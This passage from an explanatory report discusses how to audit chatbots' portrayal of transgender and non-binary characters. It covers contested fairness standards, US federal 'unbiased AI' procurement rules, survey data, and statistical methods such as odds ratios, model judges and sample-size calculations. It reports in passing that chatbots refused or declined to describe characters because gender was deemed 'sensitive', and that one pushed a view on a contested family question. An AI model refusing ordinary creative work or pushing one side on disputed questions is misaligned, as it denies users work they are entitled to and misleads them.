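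The choice of standard matters less for hardship than these disagreements suggest. If nearly every story about a non-binary person running an errand is about discrimination, the chatbot fails under equal treatment, under the stereotype-breaking approach and under a plain reading of the request. It probably also fails under a standard based on measured hardship, because most errands pass without incident. An auditor can report that result without settling which standard is right. The choice matters more for absence. A chatbot that writes a thousand characters and marks none of them as transgender fails if the standard is the population rate but passes if the standard is to add nothing the user didn't request.

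### The charge that chatbots already take sides

So far the argument has been among people who accept transgender and non-binary identities. Others think chatbots already promote a contested view of gender, and that adding more transgender characters would make this worse.

The philosopher Kathleen Stock's *Material Girls* (2021) carefully sets out what supporters call the gender-critical position. Stock holds that being a woman or a man is a matter of biological sex, that nobody can change sex, and that an inner sense of gender doesn't alter which of the two a person is. She also supports legal protection for transgender people against discrimination. On this view, using the word "cisgender" concedes too much, because it implies that everyone has a gender that either matches their sex or doesn't. Also on this view, neither a chatbot that calls a transgender woman "she" nor an auditor who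 marks "he" as an error is being neutral.

Using a neutral pronoun wouldn't answer this objection. The chatbot has to refer to its characters somehow, and if it avoided pronouns only for transgender characters, it would mark them out in a new way. Any scoring rule for misgendering takes a position on the objection, so an auditor can't present the rule as free of values. The auditor can defend that position, for instance by arguing that people are generally entitled to decide how others address them, or that a chatbot should use the pronouns its user supplied.

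Critics have some evidence that chatbots have favored one side. In a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Ungless and colleagues noticed many users trying to debate transgender issues with the chatbot, which typically gave pro-trans answers. One user asked whether it was prejudice for a parent not to want their children exposed to "transgender ideology". The chatbot replied that such exposure could help children develop empathy, and the user swore at it. The answer pushed a view on a question about family life where reasonable people differ. The observation was informal, and the models in that collection are old.

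A gender-critical reader who asked for a story about buying a car would be as irritated as the non-binary readers in the interviews to get one about pronouns. But they would disagree about the cisgender default. The non-binary readers would want more transgender characters in ordinary stories, while the gender-critical reader might see each of those characters as an intrusion.

### The US government's order on "woke AI"

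President Trump made a version of the critics' case official in an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Its opening section calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a destructive ideology, and defines DEI in AI to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the incorporation of concepts such as "transgenderism". Its examples include a chatbot that said a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

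These examples have different faults. Historical evidence can show that a picture of a Viking is wrong. The answer about the apocalypse is a failure to weigh a small wrong against a catastrophe, and people on both sides of the gender dispute would reject it. Neither example shows that a transgender character in an invented story is a distortion.

The order requires models to be truthful when users want facts and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A transgender character therefore seems to be allowed when a user asks for one. The rule is harder to apply when the user doesn't ask. A developer who adjusted a model to include more transgender people would be deliberately changing representation, which the order names as a problem, while one who left the cisgender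 default alone would have done nothing deliberate. On that reading, the default counts as neutral and the correction as ideological, although both affect who appears.

The White House budget office's follow-up memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), repeats the two requirements but doesn't mention gender. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must request basic documents from sellers and may ask for more, including the standing instructions given to a model and the results of political bias tests that use paired prompts. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

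In late 2026 the policy remained in force, though some of its language was softening. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Technology companies objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency mostly removed that phrase, along with the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments", and now requires "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. But it kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives the effective date as 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come. A day later, a Pentagon official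 told purchasing staff that compliance with the White House rules was mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The government has yet to publicly apply the tests that would determine whether an unrequested transgender baker counts as unsolicited ideological content.

### Neutrality on disputed questions

Many of the survey respondents didn't want a chatbot to be neutral. Ungless and colleagues had asked them how a chatbot should respond on four disputed topics and offered four approaches.

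| Topic | Refuse | Both sides, no endorsement | Both sides, endorse pro-trans side | Pro-trans side only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using bathrooms that match one's gender | 4 | 21 | 50 | 29 |
| Competing in the sports category that matches one's gender | 6 | 27 | 54 | 17 |
| Access to transition-related medical care under 18 | 6 | 23 | 48 | 27 |
| Whether growing numbers reflect awareness or a fad | 6 | 20 | 46 | 32 |

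On every topic, the most common choice was to present both sides and endorse the pro-trans one. Including those who wanted only the pro-trans side presented, 71 to 79 of the 104 respondents, depending on the topic, wanted the chatbot to take that side. Around a fifth to a quarter preferred no endorsement. One respondent thought AI should usually be neutral but made an exception here because they thought the other side was badly misinformed. The sample answer for the most popular option called the opposing view a "persistent regressive belief", so it is hard to tell whether respondents wanted that tone or only wanted the chatbot to correct errors.

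Developers have described a different goal, which is to treat political views even-handedly. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI counted it as bias when ChatGPT presented political opinions as its own, amplified a user's slant or covered only one of several legitimate views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that asks for opposing positions in paired prompts and compares the quality of the answers. A chatbot that took one side on bathroom access would probably do badly on tests like these, even though it would please most of the survey respondents. Its results would depend heavily on which claims the developer treats as opinions and which as established facts.

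### What evidence could settle

Evidence could settle more of this dispute than its tone suggests. Surveys can estimate how many people are transgender and how many of them have been homeless, as long as the surveys continue to include those questions. An auditor can count how often hardship appears in a chatbot's stories and check whether the chatbot gives a gender-critical essay the same care as a pro-trans one. Experiments could test how stories affect readers, since much of the case for stereotype-breaking fiction depends on that effect. Some parts of the four disputed topics are also factual, including how a medical treatment affects patients and how much athletic advantage remains after hormone treatment.

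Other parts of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data. Two people could agree on every measurement of athletic performance and still disagree about how to weigh fairness against inclusion. A survey can't show whether "woman" should refer to sex or to gender, or whether the wishes of the people portrayed should count for more than those of other readers. It also can't show whether a fictional world should reflect real-world demographics.

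An auditor can choose a standard before running the test, explain the choice, and publish the counts along with the verdict. Readers who reject that standard learn nothing from a verdict of "biased" alone, but they can apply their own if the report also states, for example, that 70 of 100 stories about transgender bakers centred on rejection, compared with 5 of 100 about other bakers.

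## Testing stories in which the identity is named

An auditor gets figures like the ones for the bakers by using paired prompts, such as a request for a story about a transgender man who opens a bakery and the same request about a man. Because the first request also introduces the subject of gender, a careful test adds a third about a "cisgender man".

Researchers also need to choose pronouns carefully. Ungless and colleagues adapted their prompts from real users' ChatGPT requests and changed every pronoun to "they" to keep the versions otherwise identical. For example, a request for a story about a man discovering "his" ability to stop time became one about a man discovering "their" ability. A chatbot might take "they" as a hint that the man is non-binary, which would make the stories about different groups more alike than they are in ordinary use.

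An auditor also has to choose between sending a few requests many times and sending many requests once. Gaba and colleagues repeated their requests, which shows how much the answers to one request vary, but they covered only four subjects. Ungless and colleagues sent 36 different requests once per identity term, which gives better evidence of whether a pattern extends beyond a few subjects but weaker evidence about any single request.

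### Comparing words

The simplest way to compare two batches is to count words. Gaba and colleagues recorded the adjectives, difficulties, goals and symbols in ChatGPT's 40 texts for each term. These are some of their counts:

| | Non-binary person | Woman | Man | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Resilience" or "resilient" | 21 | 27 | 16 | 14 |
| "Determination" | 5 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Job applications as a difficulty | 5 | not listed | 6 | not listed |
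| Misgendering as a difficulty | 13 | not listed | not listed | not listed |

The counts for men and women show that "resilience" isn't particular to the non-binary characters. Someone who complained based only on screenshots of non-binary characters would miss this, because they would have no comparison group.

Misgendering separates the groups much better, and an odds ratio puts a number on the difference. The odds of a word in a group are the number of stories that contain it divided by the number that don't. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's:

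odds ratio = (stories with the word ÷ stories without it, in group A) ÷ (stories with the word ÷ stories without it, in group B)

A ratio of 1 means no difference. Assuming for now that each count in the table is a separate story, the ratio of non-binary characters to men for "resilience" is (21 ÷ 19) ÷ (16 ÷ 24) ≈ 1.7. With only 40 stories in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.0, so the true ratio could easily be 1. Compared with women, the ratio is (21 ÷ 19) ÷ (27 ÷ 13) ≈ 0.5, a difference in the opposite direction.

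For misgendering, the formula divides by zero if no man in the stories was misgendered. The usual remedy is to add a small number to every count, which is called smoothing. Adding a half gives (13.5 ÷ 27.5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 40.5) ≈ 40, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 700. Adding one instead gives about 20. The data therefore show that misgendering was more common in the stories about non-binary characters, but not how many times more common.

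Even that depends on whether the 13 mentions of misgendering came from 13 different stories, which the paper doesn't report. If they came from only five, the ratio would drop to about 13 and its interval would include 1, at least in a comparison with the men alone. Gaba and colleagues also list only the common difficulties for each group, so the zero for men is an assumption, although a safe one. An auditor can avoid the first problem by publishing how many stories contain a word as well as how many times it appears.

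### Letting the texts supply the words

Cheng and colleagues ask a model for personas, descriptions of imagined people from various groups, and then look for the words that distinguish a marked group's personas from those of the unmarked group. Because they don't choose the words in advance, they can find patterns that an auditor who counts only "resilience" and "misgendering" would miss. Most later word comparisons build on this method.

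Personas written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained more stereotypes than texts people had written in response to the same prompts. But the human texts came from an earlier study of racial stereotypes, so the comparison doesn't show how people would write about a non-binary character. A similar comparison for transgender and non-binary characters would be useful, since the best defence of the chatbots is that a novelist given the same request would write the same way.

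*Queer People are People First* (2023), an early study of sexual orientation, reported that language models often depicted queer people as struggling. It covered only gay and straight men and women. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) added bisexual and non-binary people but did not include transgender people as a group.

Ostrow and Lopez used the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that describes stereotypes on two scales: warmth (qualities such as kindness and sincerity) and competence (qualities such as confidence and skill). Earlier research had found that people tend to feel contempt for groups they rate low on both, and to neglect or harass them more often. The theory so offers a possible link between how a text portrays a group and how readers treat its members, which a word count does not.

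Ostrow and Lopez first asked 97 people how society sees seven groups: women, men, heterosexuals, lesbians, gay men, bisexuals and non-binary people. The participants, only about 2% of whom were non-binary, were not giving their own opinions. The words they gave most often for non-binary people were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak". In August 2024, Ostrow and Lopez put the same kinds of questions to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2. The models were more complimentary, and GPT-3.5's words for non-binary people included "inclusive", "empathetic" and "courageous". But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 placed the groups in much the same relative positions as the participants had, while Gemini's ratings followed a different pattern.

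A survey answer is not a story, so the next step was to ask each model for character descriptions and stories. These are the words most strongly associated with three of the groups:

| Model | Non-binary | Men | Heterosexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | individual, character, community, friends, beacon | dragon, demeanor, appearance, courage, shoulders | family, kindness, laughter, handsome, attention |
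| Gemini 1.5 Flash | gender, expectations, empathy, creative, colours | knowledge, family, shoulders, physical, mischievous | power, comfort, coffee, silence, genuine |
| Llama 2 | gender, grace, challenges, fluid, slender | man, shoulders, understanding, adventure, provide | self, lean, respect, comfortable, traditional |

The words listed for men include "shoulders" and "dragon", those for heterosexual characters include "coffee", and those for non-binary characters include "gender". This supports the complaint about a focus on identity. Ostrow and Lopez also report that all three models frequently used words about struggle for non-binary, bisexual and lesbian characters, giving "challenges", "justice" and "messy" as examples. The lists are weaker evidence for this claim. "Challenges" is the only plain hardship word among the 15 for non-binary characters, the bisexual lists contain none,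 and "messy" is on Gemini's list for gay men. The quoted passages are more persuasive. In one, "whispers and sideways glances" follow a non-binary character, and in another, villagers condemn a bisexual character as a deviant.

The scoring also explains some oddities in the lists. Ostrow and Lopez call their measure an odds ratio but define it as a ratio of two probabilities:

score = probability of the word in one group's texts ÷ probability of the word whatever the group

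For the ChatGPT counts above, this gives "misgendering" a score of (13 ÷ 40) ÷ (13 ÷ 160) = 4, although the true odds ratio was about 40. With four groups of equal size, 4 is the maximum score, and a word reaches it by occurring in only one group. With seven groups of equal size, the maximum is 7, whether the word occurs in that group's texts once or fifty times. A single story about a man and a dragon could therefore put "dragon" at the top of the list. A minimum number of stories or a significance test would filter out such words.

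Measuring warmth and competence was an imprecise way to test this complaint. Ostrow and Lopez acknowledge that the scoring counts words such as "brave" and "resilient" as signs of competence, although such words also allude to discrimination. A story that praises a non-binary accountant for the courage to come to work could therefore score well, even though some non-binary readers dislike such stories.

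Refusals are another gap in the data. Gemini refused about a third of the prompts in early trials, so Ostrow and Lopez turned off its safety settings. This probably didn't distort the word lists, because they had found little difference in the texts that got through. But the results don't reflect what a user with the normal settings would have received.

### Comparing sentences without stories

An auditor who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words doesn't need to generate stories. The auditor can write two sentences that differ only in the identity term and check which term makes the rest of the sentence more probable.

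Beuk and Spanakis (2026), in *WinoQueer-NL*, did this for Dutch with 42,906 sentence pairs. They translated an English set, asked 43 Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes they recognised, and kept 145 of 171. The participants' own suggestions produced 22 more, including that people in the community have blue hair or wear nail polish. One pair of sentences, translated into English, reads "Jamie is transgender and wants to stand in their parents' way" and "Jamie is cis and wants to stand in their parents' way". The score for each sentence adds up the log-probabilities of the words the two have in common:

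score = 100 × Σ log P(shared word | the other words the model can see)

If the model scores the shared words higher after "transgender" than after "cis", the result for that pair matches the stereotype. The bias score is the percentage of pairs that match, so 50 means that results for and against the stereotype are equally common.

Across 13 models, the average score was 79 for non-binary people and 74 for transgender people, compared with 37 for gay people. Beuk and Spanakis reported each group separately, which revealed a problem that the overall average of close to 50 would have hidden. Models also differed widely. For transgender people, a large Dutch version of GPT-2 scored 97 and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 24.

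These results extend the evidence beyond English and cover insults that a chatbot would rarely write in a story. But some of the effect may come from the comparison term, because "cis" is an uncommon word and might make whatever follows it less probable. Beuk and Spanakis warn that such scores can't establish whether a model is fair and don't necessarily predict how it behaves in use. All the models were small, and several were older than ChatGPT.

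Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink tested models in a way that is closer to ordinary use. For their QueerGen project, they had 14 models complete sentences such as "The ___ is very good at", with and without identity terms like "nonbinary" and "cisgender", and measured how positive the completed sentences were. Sentences with no identity term were generally the most positive, and those with queer terms the least. The bias was different in Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose sentences were most positive with terms such as "cisgender" and "straight", less positive with queer terms, and least positive with no identity term.

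### Classifying whole stories

Word counts miss context. The sentence "Nobody ever misgenders Sam" would still count as a use of "misgenders", and a story about a father who won't use his daughter's name might contain none of the counted words. The alternative is to read each story and decide whether it has a particular fault. People can do this for a few hundred stories, but for thousands researchers usually use a model judge, a language model that classifies the tested models' outputs.

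Ungless and colleagues ran the main test of stories whose characters are named as transgender or non-binary. Their 36 requests came from real conversations and were mostly about everyday or fantastical subjects, such as buying a house by the sea, wearing dental braces for 20 years or crash-landing on a planet. They combined each request with 27 identity phrases, making 972 prompts. Fifteen phrases were for non-binary identities, six were for transgender people, three were for people described as cisgender, and three were "person", "man" and "woman".

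They sent all 972 prompts to ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OLMo 2, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the outputs. For each fault, they gave it a definition, an example and some signs to look for, and asked for a one-word answer followed by a justification. For instance, they defined a focus on negative experiences as text mainly about negative experiences "directly tied to a person's gender identity".

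Ungless and colleagues tested whether the rates of three of the faults differed between identity categories. They mostly used a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the category made no difference. The larger the statistic (χ²), the harder the result is to explain by chance.

| Model | Focus on negative experiences | Inspirational content | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
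| ChatGPT 3.5 | χ² = 16.6, p < .001 | χ² = 23.8, p < .001 | χ² = 12.0, p = .007 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | χ² = 25.8, p < .001 | not significant | no difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | χ² = 22.9, p < .001 | not significant | not significant |
| OLMo 2 | p = .019 (Fisher's exact test) | χ² = 30.0, p < .001 | not significant |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no significant difference reported | not significant | not significant |

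Four of the five models focused on negative experiences more often when the character was transgender or non-binary. Of those four, ChatGPT and OLMo also wrote more inspirational content about these characters, but the two Gemini models did not, so a developer can't assume that a model with one fault has the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant difference on any of the three measures, which suggests that naming the identity doesn't inevitably produce the pattern. ChatGPT also refused more often when the character was transgender, but not when the character was non-binary.

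With 15 comparisons, one or two may look significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about .003. The results marked p < .001 would pass, but OLMo's focus on negative experiences and ChatGPT's refusals would not. The chi-squared test also treats the 972 responses as independent, although each request produced 27 of them. Comparing the transgender and cisgender versions of the same request would make better use of the pairing.

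The statistics also don't show how common the hardship was. If 15% of the stories about transgender and non-binary characters and 2% of the others focused on it, a simple two-group test on this many stories would give a χ² of about 27. Shares of 40% and 21% would give about 26. These percentages are invented, but they describe very different chatbots, and both results are close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 25.8. Ungless and colleagues show the actual shares only in a bar chart.

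The researchers measured how often stories focused on transition or gender identity but did not formally compare groups on either. Transition was the focus of about 20% of stories from the two Gemini models and a smaller share from the others. Most of their survey respondents had set a limit of half, and every model was well within it. Gender identity was the focus of more than 10% of the stories about transgender and non-binary characters from every model, including Claude, and the Gemini models again had the highest rates.

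The first complaint seems valid, but the problem looks less extreme in these results than in Alex's five storylines. Most responses to these everyday requests did not focus on transition. This may be because a request for a story about dental braces already includes a plot, whereas a request for five storylines about a transgender person specifies little except the identity.

### What "cisgender" did to the comparison

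When prompts specified "cisgender", ChatGPT wrote two poems that treated being cisgender as a departure from the norm. In one, the characters "embraced their new gender with all their might". When a prompt about a princess who turns into a warrior at midnight included "cisgender", ChatGPT twice used language typical of transition stories, such as a "true gender identity". The words "man", "woman" and "person" alone never had this effect.

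The models apparently associated the word "cisgender" with transgender subjects, which makes sense because people mostly use the word when discussing them. So "cisgender man" isn't a neutral comparison term either. Its odd results suggest that merely mentioning gender can steer a story towards that subject, which helps explain the stories about transgender characters. But the effect was limited, and most of the distorted stories came from a request about a magical transformation.

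The models misinterpreted some of the less familiar identity terms. A "demiman" is a person who identifies partly as a man, but ChatGPT wrote the character as half human and half machine, facing discrimination from both humans and robots because of his mixed nature. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote about outsiders when asked about a "maverique", a person whose gender is neither male nor female nor in between. If a judge counted the half-robot's troubles as hardship tied to gender, the result would reflect ChatGPT's misreading of the term.

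Reading the stories also revealed patterns that none of the judge's questions covered. The two Gemini models used "chrysalis" only in stories with transgender or non-binary characters, as the name of a dance routine, a lingerie shop or a planet, or as a metaphor for change. In ChatGPT's stories, the word "healer" appeared only when the character was Two-Spirit. One such use is unobjectionable in a single story, but comparing words across stories would soon reveal the pattern, which is a good reason to use both a judge and a word comparison on the same stories.

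### How far to trust the judge

The judge counts negative experiences only if they are hardships tied to gender, so it would count a non-binary character's trouble with pronouns but not a man's 20 years of painful dental braces. This definition suits a test for marginalisation framing, but it means that stories about "a man" will nearly always have a low rate of negative experiences, however much the man suffers. The results therefore can't show whether transgender characters suffered more in total than other characters.

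The instructions were also slightly inconsistent. The definition required hardship to be the main focus of the text, but the listed signs included "mentions" of prejudice or exclusion. A judge that relied on the signs might flag a cheerful story in which the heroine recalls one rude landlord. Many of the survey respondents who wanted some mention of marginalisation would have welcomed that story.

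To validate a judge, researchers compare its answers with those of human readers. Ungless and colleagues checked about 20 responses for each combination of model and fault. With five models and seven faults, that makes roughly 700 of about 34,000 judgements, or 2%. Two of the researchers labelled each response, and a third broke ties. They summarised the accuracy with F1, which combines two measures:

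precision = correct "yes" answers ÷ all the judge's "yes" answers

recall = correct "yes" answers ÷ all the responses that human readers marked "yes"

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated F1 for the "no" answers in the same way and took a weighted average of the two. A perfect judge would score 1. The scores for negative experiences ranged from 0.75 on Gemini 1.5 Flash's stories to 0.88 on OLMo's, and those for transition ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. The judge, which had counted elves and orcs as races, did so badly at spotting descriptions of ethnicity that the researchers advised against using it for that.

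Scores of around 0.8 are good enough to support a large difference between groups if the judge makes similar mistakes in each group, which is uncertain. Suppose hardship were the focus of 5% of the stories in each group, but the judge also wrongly flagged 15% of the remaining transgender stories and 1% of the remaining cisgender ones, perhaps because the word "transgender" made a "yes" more likely. The judge would then flag 19% of the transgender stories and 6% of the cisgender ones, although there was no real difference. Ungless and colleagues published accuracy figures for each model and each fault but not for each identity category, so their check doesn't rule this out. Hiding the identity terms from the judge would be one way to test for it, although the plot would often reveal the character's identity.

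The human readers didn't always agree either. For negative experiences in ChatGPT's stories, agreement between the two researchers was only 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They also disagreed about inspirational content, because the definition didn't make clear whether other characters had to be inspired or only the reader, and that ambiguity limits how accurate any judge can be.

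Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged its own stories, and a model might rate text like its own more favourably. Its stories had the largest difference between groups for negative experiences, so there is no obvious sign of this bias. A judge from another developer would still be more convincing, but the researchers tried ChatGPT and rejected it because it reported too many faults that weren't there.

Ungless and colleagues also ran a simpler check, counting words related to inspiration and bravery, and it partly supported the judge's results. ChatGPT was about 1.5 times as likely to use these words for transgender and non-binary characters as for others. OLMo was about 1.75 times as likely to use them for transgender characters, with no difference for non-binary ones. The other three models showed no such skew. The judge had flagged the same two models, and the two methods are unlikely to share errors.

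A model judge may also be somewhat too quick to see a problem where gender is involved, and auditors should check for that. In *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 models and 247 people in the UK rated whether about 1,600 associations, such as one between being Jewish and working in finance, reinforced harmful stereotypes. The models' ratings correlated moderately with the people's (0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking). The models were slightly more lenient overall, but they rated associations involving gender as 0.12 to 0.15 points more harmful on a five-point scale than the people did. Rating harm is a different task from spotting a theme in a story, so this result may not carry over.

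### Newer models

As of December 2026, no one has published a repeat of either the Gaba or the Ungless test on the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The older studies, by Gaba and colleagues, Ostrow and Lopez, and Ungless and colleagues, all tested GPT-3.5, and two of the three tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about those models but much weaker evidence about chatbots in general.

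The closest thing to a repeat is *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025), which covers newer open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in 2026, was added after the study was first published. *Unequal Voices* compares 20 queer identity phrases, 12 of them for transgender, non-binary or genderqueer people, with both plain terms such as "woman" and more specific ones such as "cisgender woman" and "straight woman".

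The researchers had the models write letters of recommendation and conversations between landlords and tenants, doctors and patients, employers and employees, and friends, and collected 100 responses to each prompt. Most of the settings were deliberately neutral, such as a friend asking about plans for the holidays. In Gemma 3's responses to that prompt, the cisgender man talked about a small gathering at his parents' house, and the gay man talked about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

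To compare whole batches, Ghosal and colleagues sorted the responses into topics by computer and measured how far the mix of topics differed between groups. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each group's mix with the average of the two:

divergence(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

Jensen-Shannon divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. With base-2 logarithms, identical mixes score 0 and mixes with no topic in common score 1. For example, if 90% of one group's office conversations are about deadlines and 10% about identity, and the other group's are split evenly, the divergence is about 0.15.

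In all five settings, the topics for queer characters differed significantly both from those for characters described in plain terms and from those for characters labelled "cisgender" or "straight". Queer characters talked more about pronouns, misgendering and conflict over their identity. Conversations with queer patients were more often about sexual health or transition, while other patients had a wider range of complaints. Some transgender people call a similar pattern in real health care "trans broken arm syndrome", because a patient who comes in with a broken arm ends up answering questions about gender.

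Letters of recommendation were the exception. They shared many topics across all the groups, which Ghosal and colleagues describe as near-parity. A recommendation letter has a fixed purpose and a conventional form, so the writer has less to invent. Like the results for dental braces and crash landings, this suggests that a focus on identity is most likely when the request leaves the subject open.

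Ghosal and colleagues also removed the identity terms from some of the conversations and asked LGBTQ+ raters to guess whether each speaker was queer. From the guesses, they estimated that 38% of the queer characters' texts from Gemma 3 and 74% of those from Llama 3.3 still revealed the speaker's identity. However, all the published results combine transgender and non-binary characters with gay and lesbian ones. Much of the effect might come from gay and lesbian characters, such as the gay man with the tactless aunt.

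*StereoTales*, the largest recent set of stories, covers much newer commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as being non-binary or transgender, and one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to hospital. The researchers then recorded which other traits the models added. They used the same kind of ratio as Ostrow and Lopez, but also required statistical significance and a score of at least 2.

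All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries, and the human raters considered that association a harmful stereotype. This is the best evidence that newer chatbots still follow a pattern when they write non-binary characters. But Le Jeune and colleagues recorded jobs, incomes, religions and similar facts, not what the stories were about. Their data would be the same whether a non-binary illustrator spent the story winning at chess or explaining pronouns to the other player.

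## Testing who appears when no gender is named

An auditor can test a chatbot's default by leaving gender out of the request and looking at what the chatbot supplies. Gaba and colleagues did this on a small scale with their 40 texts about "a person". ChatGPT called 22 of the characters "she" and 15 "he", and used no pronoun for the other three. It never used "they", although it did so consistently when the request specified a non-binary person.

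The lead of "she" over "he" could easily be chance, because 37 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The three characters without pronouns had neutral names such as Alex. Alex was also ChatGPT's most frequent name for both non-binary characters and men, so a reader can't tell the gender of these three.

### What the default looks like in text

A cisnormative default also affects what a text explains. In the first trials by Ungless and colleagues, chatbots stated pronouns only for transgender and non-binary characters, and gave a transgender character's former name without being asked, as in "Sarah, formerly known as Steve". Sometimes a chatbot declined to describe a character because gender identity was a sensitive topic. This didn't happen when the prompt said nothing about being transgender, even though calling a cisgender man "he" also deals with gender.

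Adding the word "cisgender" to a request, which should only make the default explicit, can steer a text towards transgender subjects, as it did in two of ChatGPT's poems. Another prompt with the word produced a muscular character named Alex, "of Latinx descent", whom ChatGPT called "they". Readers could take Alex for non-binary because of the pronoun and "Latinx", a gender-neutral form of "Latino". The pronoun may be a side effect of the prompts, in which the researchers had changed every "he" and "she" to "they". A user who wants a cisgender character may therefore get slightly better results by leaving the word out.

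Researchers can make the same assumption when they audit models. In their main test, Ungless and colleagues classed the terms "person", "man" and "woman" as implicitly cisgender. Most readers would take them that way, but the researchers were assuming who would appear in the answers without checking. Each model answered 108 prompts containing these terms, and the researchers didn't count how many of the resulting characters were transgender.

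### How many characters a test needs

Suppose that a share p of people is transgender or non-binary, and that a chatbot draws each character independently at that rate. The chance that n characters include no such person is:

P(none) = (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the population is transgender or non-binary, a chatbot that matched the population perfectly would still produce no transgender or non-binary characters in about 67% of tests with 40 characters (0.99^40). The 40 texts about "a person" are therefore too few to show that the chatbot leaves such characters out. The characters in the 80 texts about "a man" and "a woman" could also have been transgender, but even with all 120 texts, the chance of finding none would be 30%.

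Finding no transgender characters in a sample of 40 also doesn't rule out that a chatbot includes far too many. Even if 7% of its characters were transgender, about one in 20 samples of that size would include none.

Setting P(none) to 5% gives the number of characters at which a complete absence becomes surprising:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That rounds up to 299 characters. Dividing 3 by the expected rate gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. At the Williams Institute's rate of 0.8% for American adults, a test needs 373 characters, while at the 3.3% rate for teenagers it needs only 90, so a test using stories about secondary-school pupils would need far fewer characters than one using stories about office workers. For non-binary adults alone, who make up about a third of transgender adults in those estimates, the number rises to about 1,100.

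These numbers are enough only to detect a complete absence. A chatbot that included transgender people at half the population rate would have a 22% chance of producing none in 300 characters. An auditor would need about 2,600 characters to have an 80% chance of detecting that shortfall.

The formula also assumes that one character doesn't affect the next, which isn't true if an auditor asks for lists of ten video-game characters, because the chatbot writes each character with the earlier ones already in the text. It might avoid repeating a type, or build the whole cast around a theme. One character from each of 300 separate conversations is better evidence than 30 lists of ten.

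### Characters whom nobody can identify

So far the calculation has assumed that an auditor recognises every transgender character, although a story may never reveal who is transgender.

Counting pronouns doesn't reliably show whether the people in a chatbot's outputs are transgender or non-binary. When Ungless and colleagues asked their 110 transgender and non-binary survey respondents which pronouns they used, 48 chose "she", 46 chose "they" and 44 chose "he", with more than one choice allowed. At least 64 didn't choose "they". Writers also often use "they" for someone whose gender they don't know, so the pronoun doesn't necessarily mean that a person is non-binary.

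The sample therefore has to grow as fewer transgender characters are identifiable. The table again assumes that 1% of characters are transgender or non-binary.

| Share of these characters whom the text identifies | Chance that 40 characters include no identifiable one | Characters needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 299 |
| Half | 82% | 598 |
| A quarter | 90% | 1,197 |
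| A tenth | 96% | 2,995 |

Larger samples can't remove the ambiguity altogether. An auditor observes only a product:

identifiable rate = share of characters who are transgender × share of those whom the text identifies

If 3,000 characters include no identifiable transgender person, the share of characters who are both transgender and identified as such in the text is probably below 0.1%. The chatbot may never write transgender characters, or 1% of its characters may be transgender but the text almost never mentions it. It's doubtful that these possibilities differ for invented people, because a character, unlike a real person, has no past beyond what the text supplies and what readers add.

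An auditor can still conclude that readers will almost never meet a character they can recognise as transgender. The participant who assumed that Grace was cisgender had a similar complaint. But this conclusion doesn't show that the chatbot falls short of the population rate, because a short account of a real transgender woman's trip to a car dealer wouldn't usually mention her history either.

Tests work better with requests where a character's being transgender or non-binary would naturally come up, such as a request for a whole life story. A list of characters with a "gender" column would identify non-binary characters but not transgender men, whose entry would be "man". A column for gender history would identify them, but it would also reveal the purpose of the test to the chatbot.

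### Reading the probabilities directly

With an openly available model, researchers can read the probability of any word, however rare, instead of sampling outputs until it appears.

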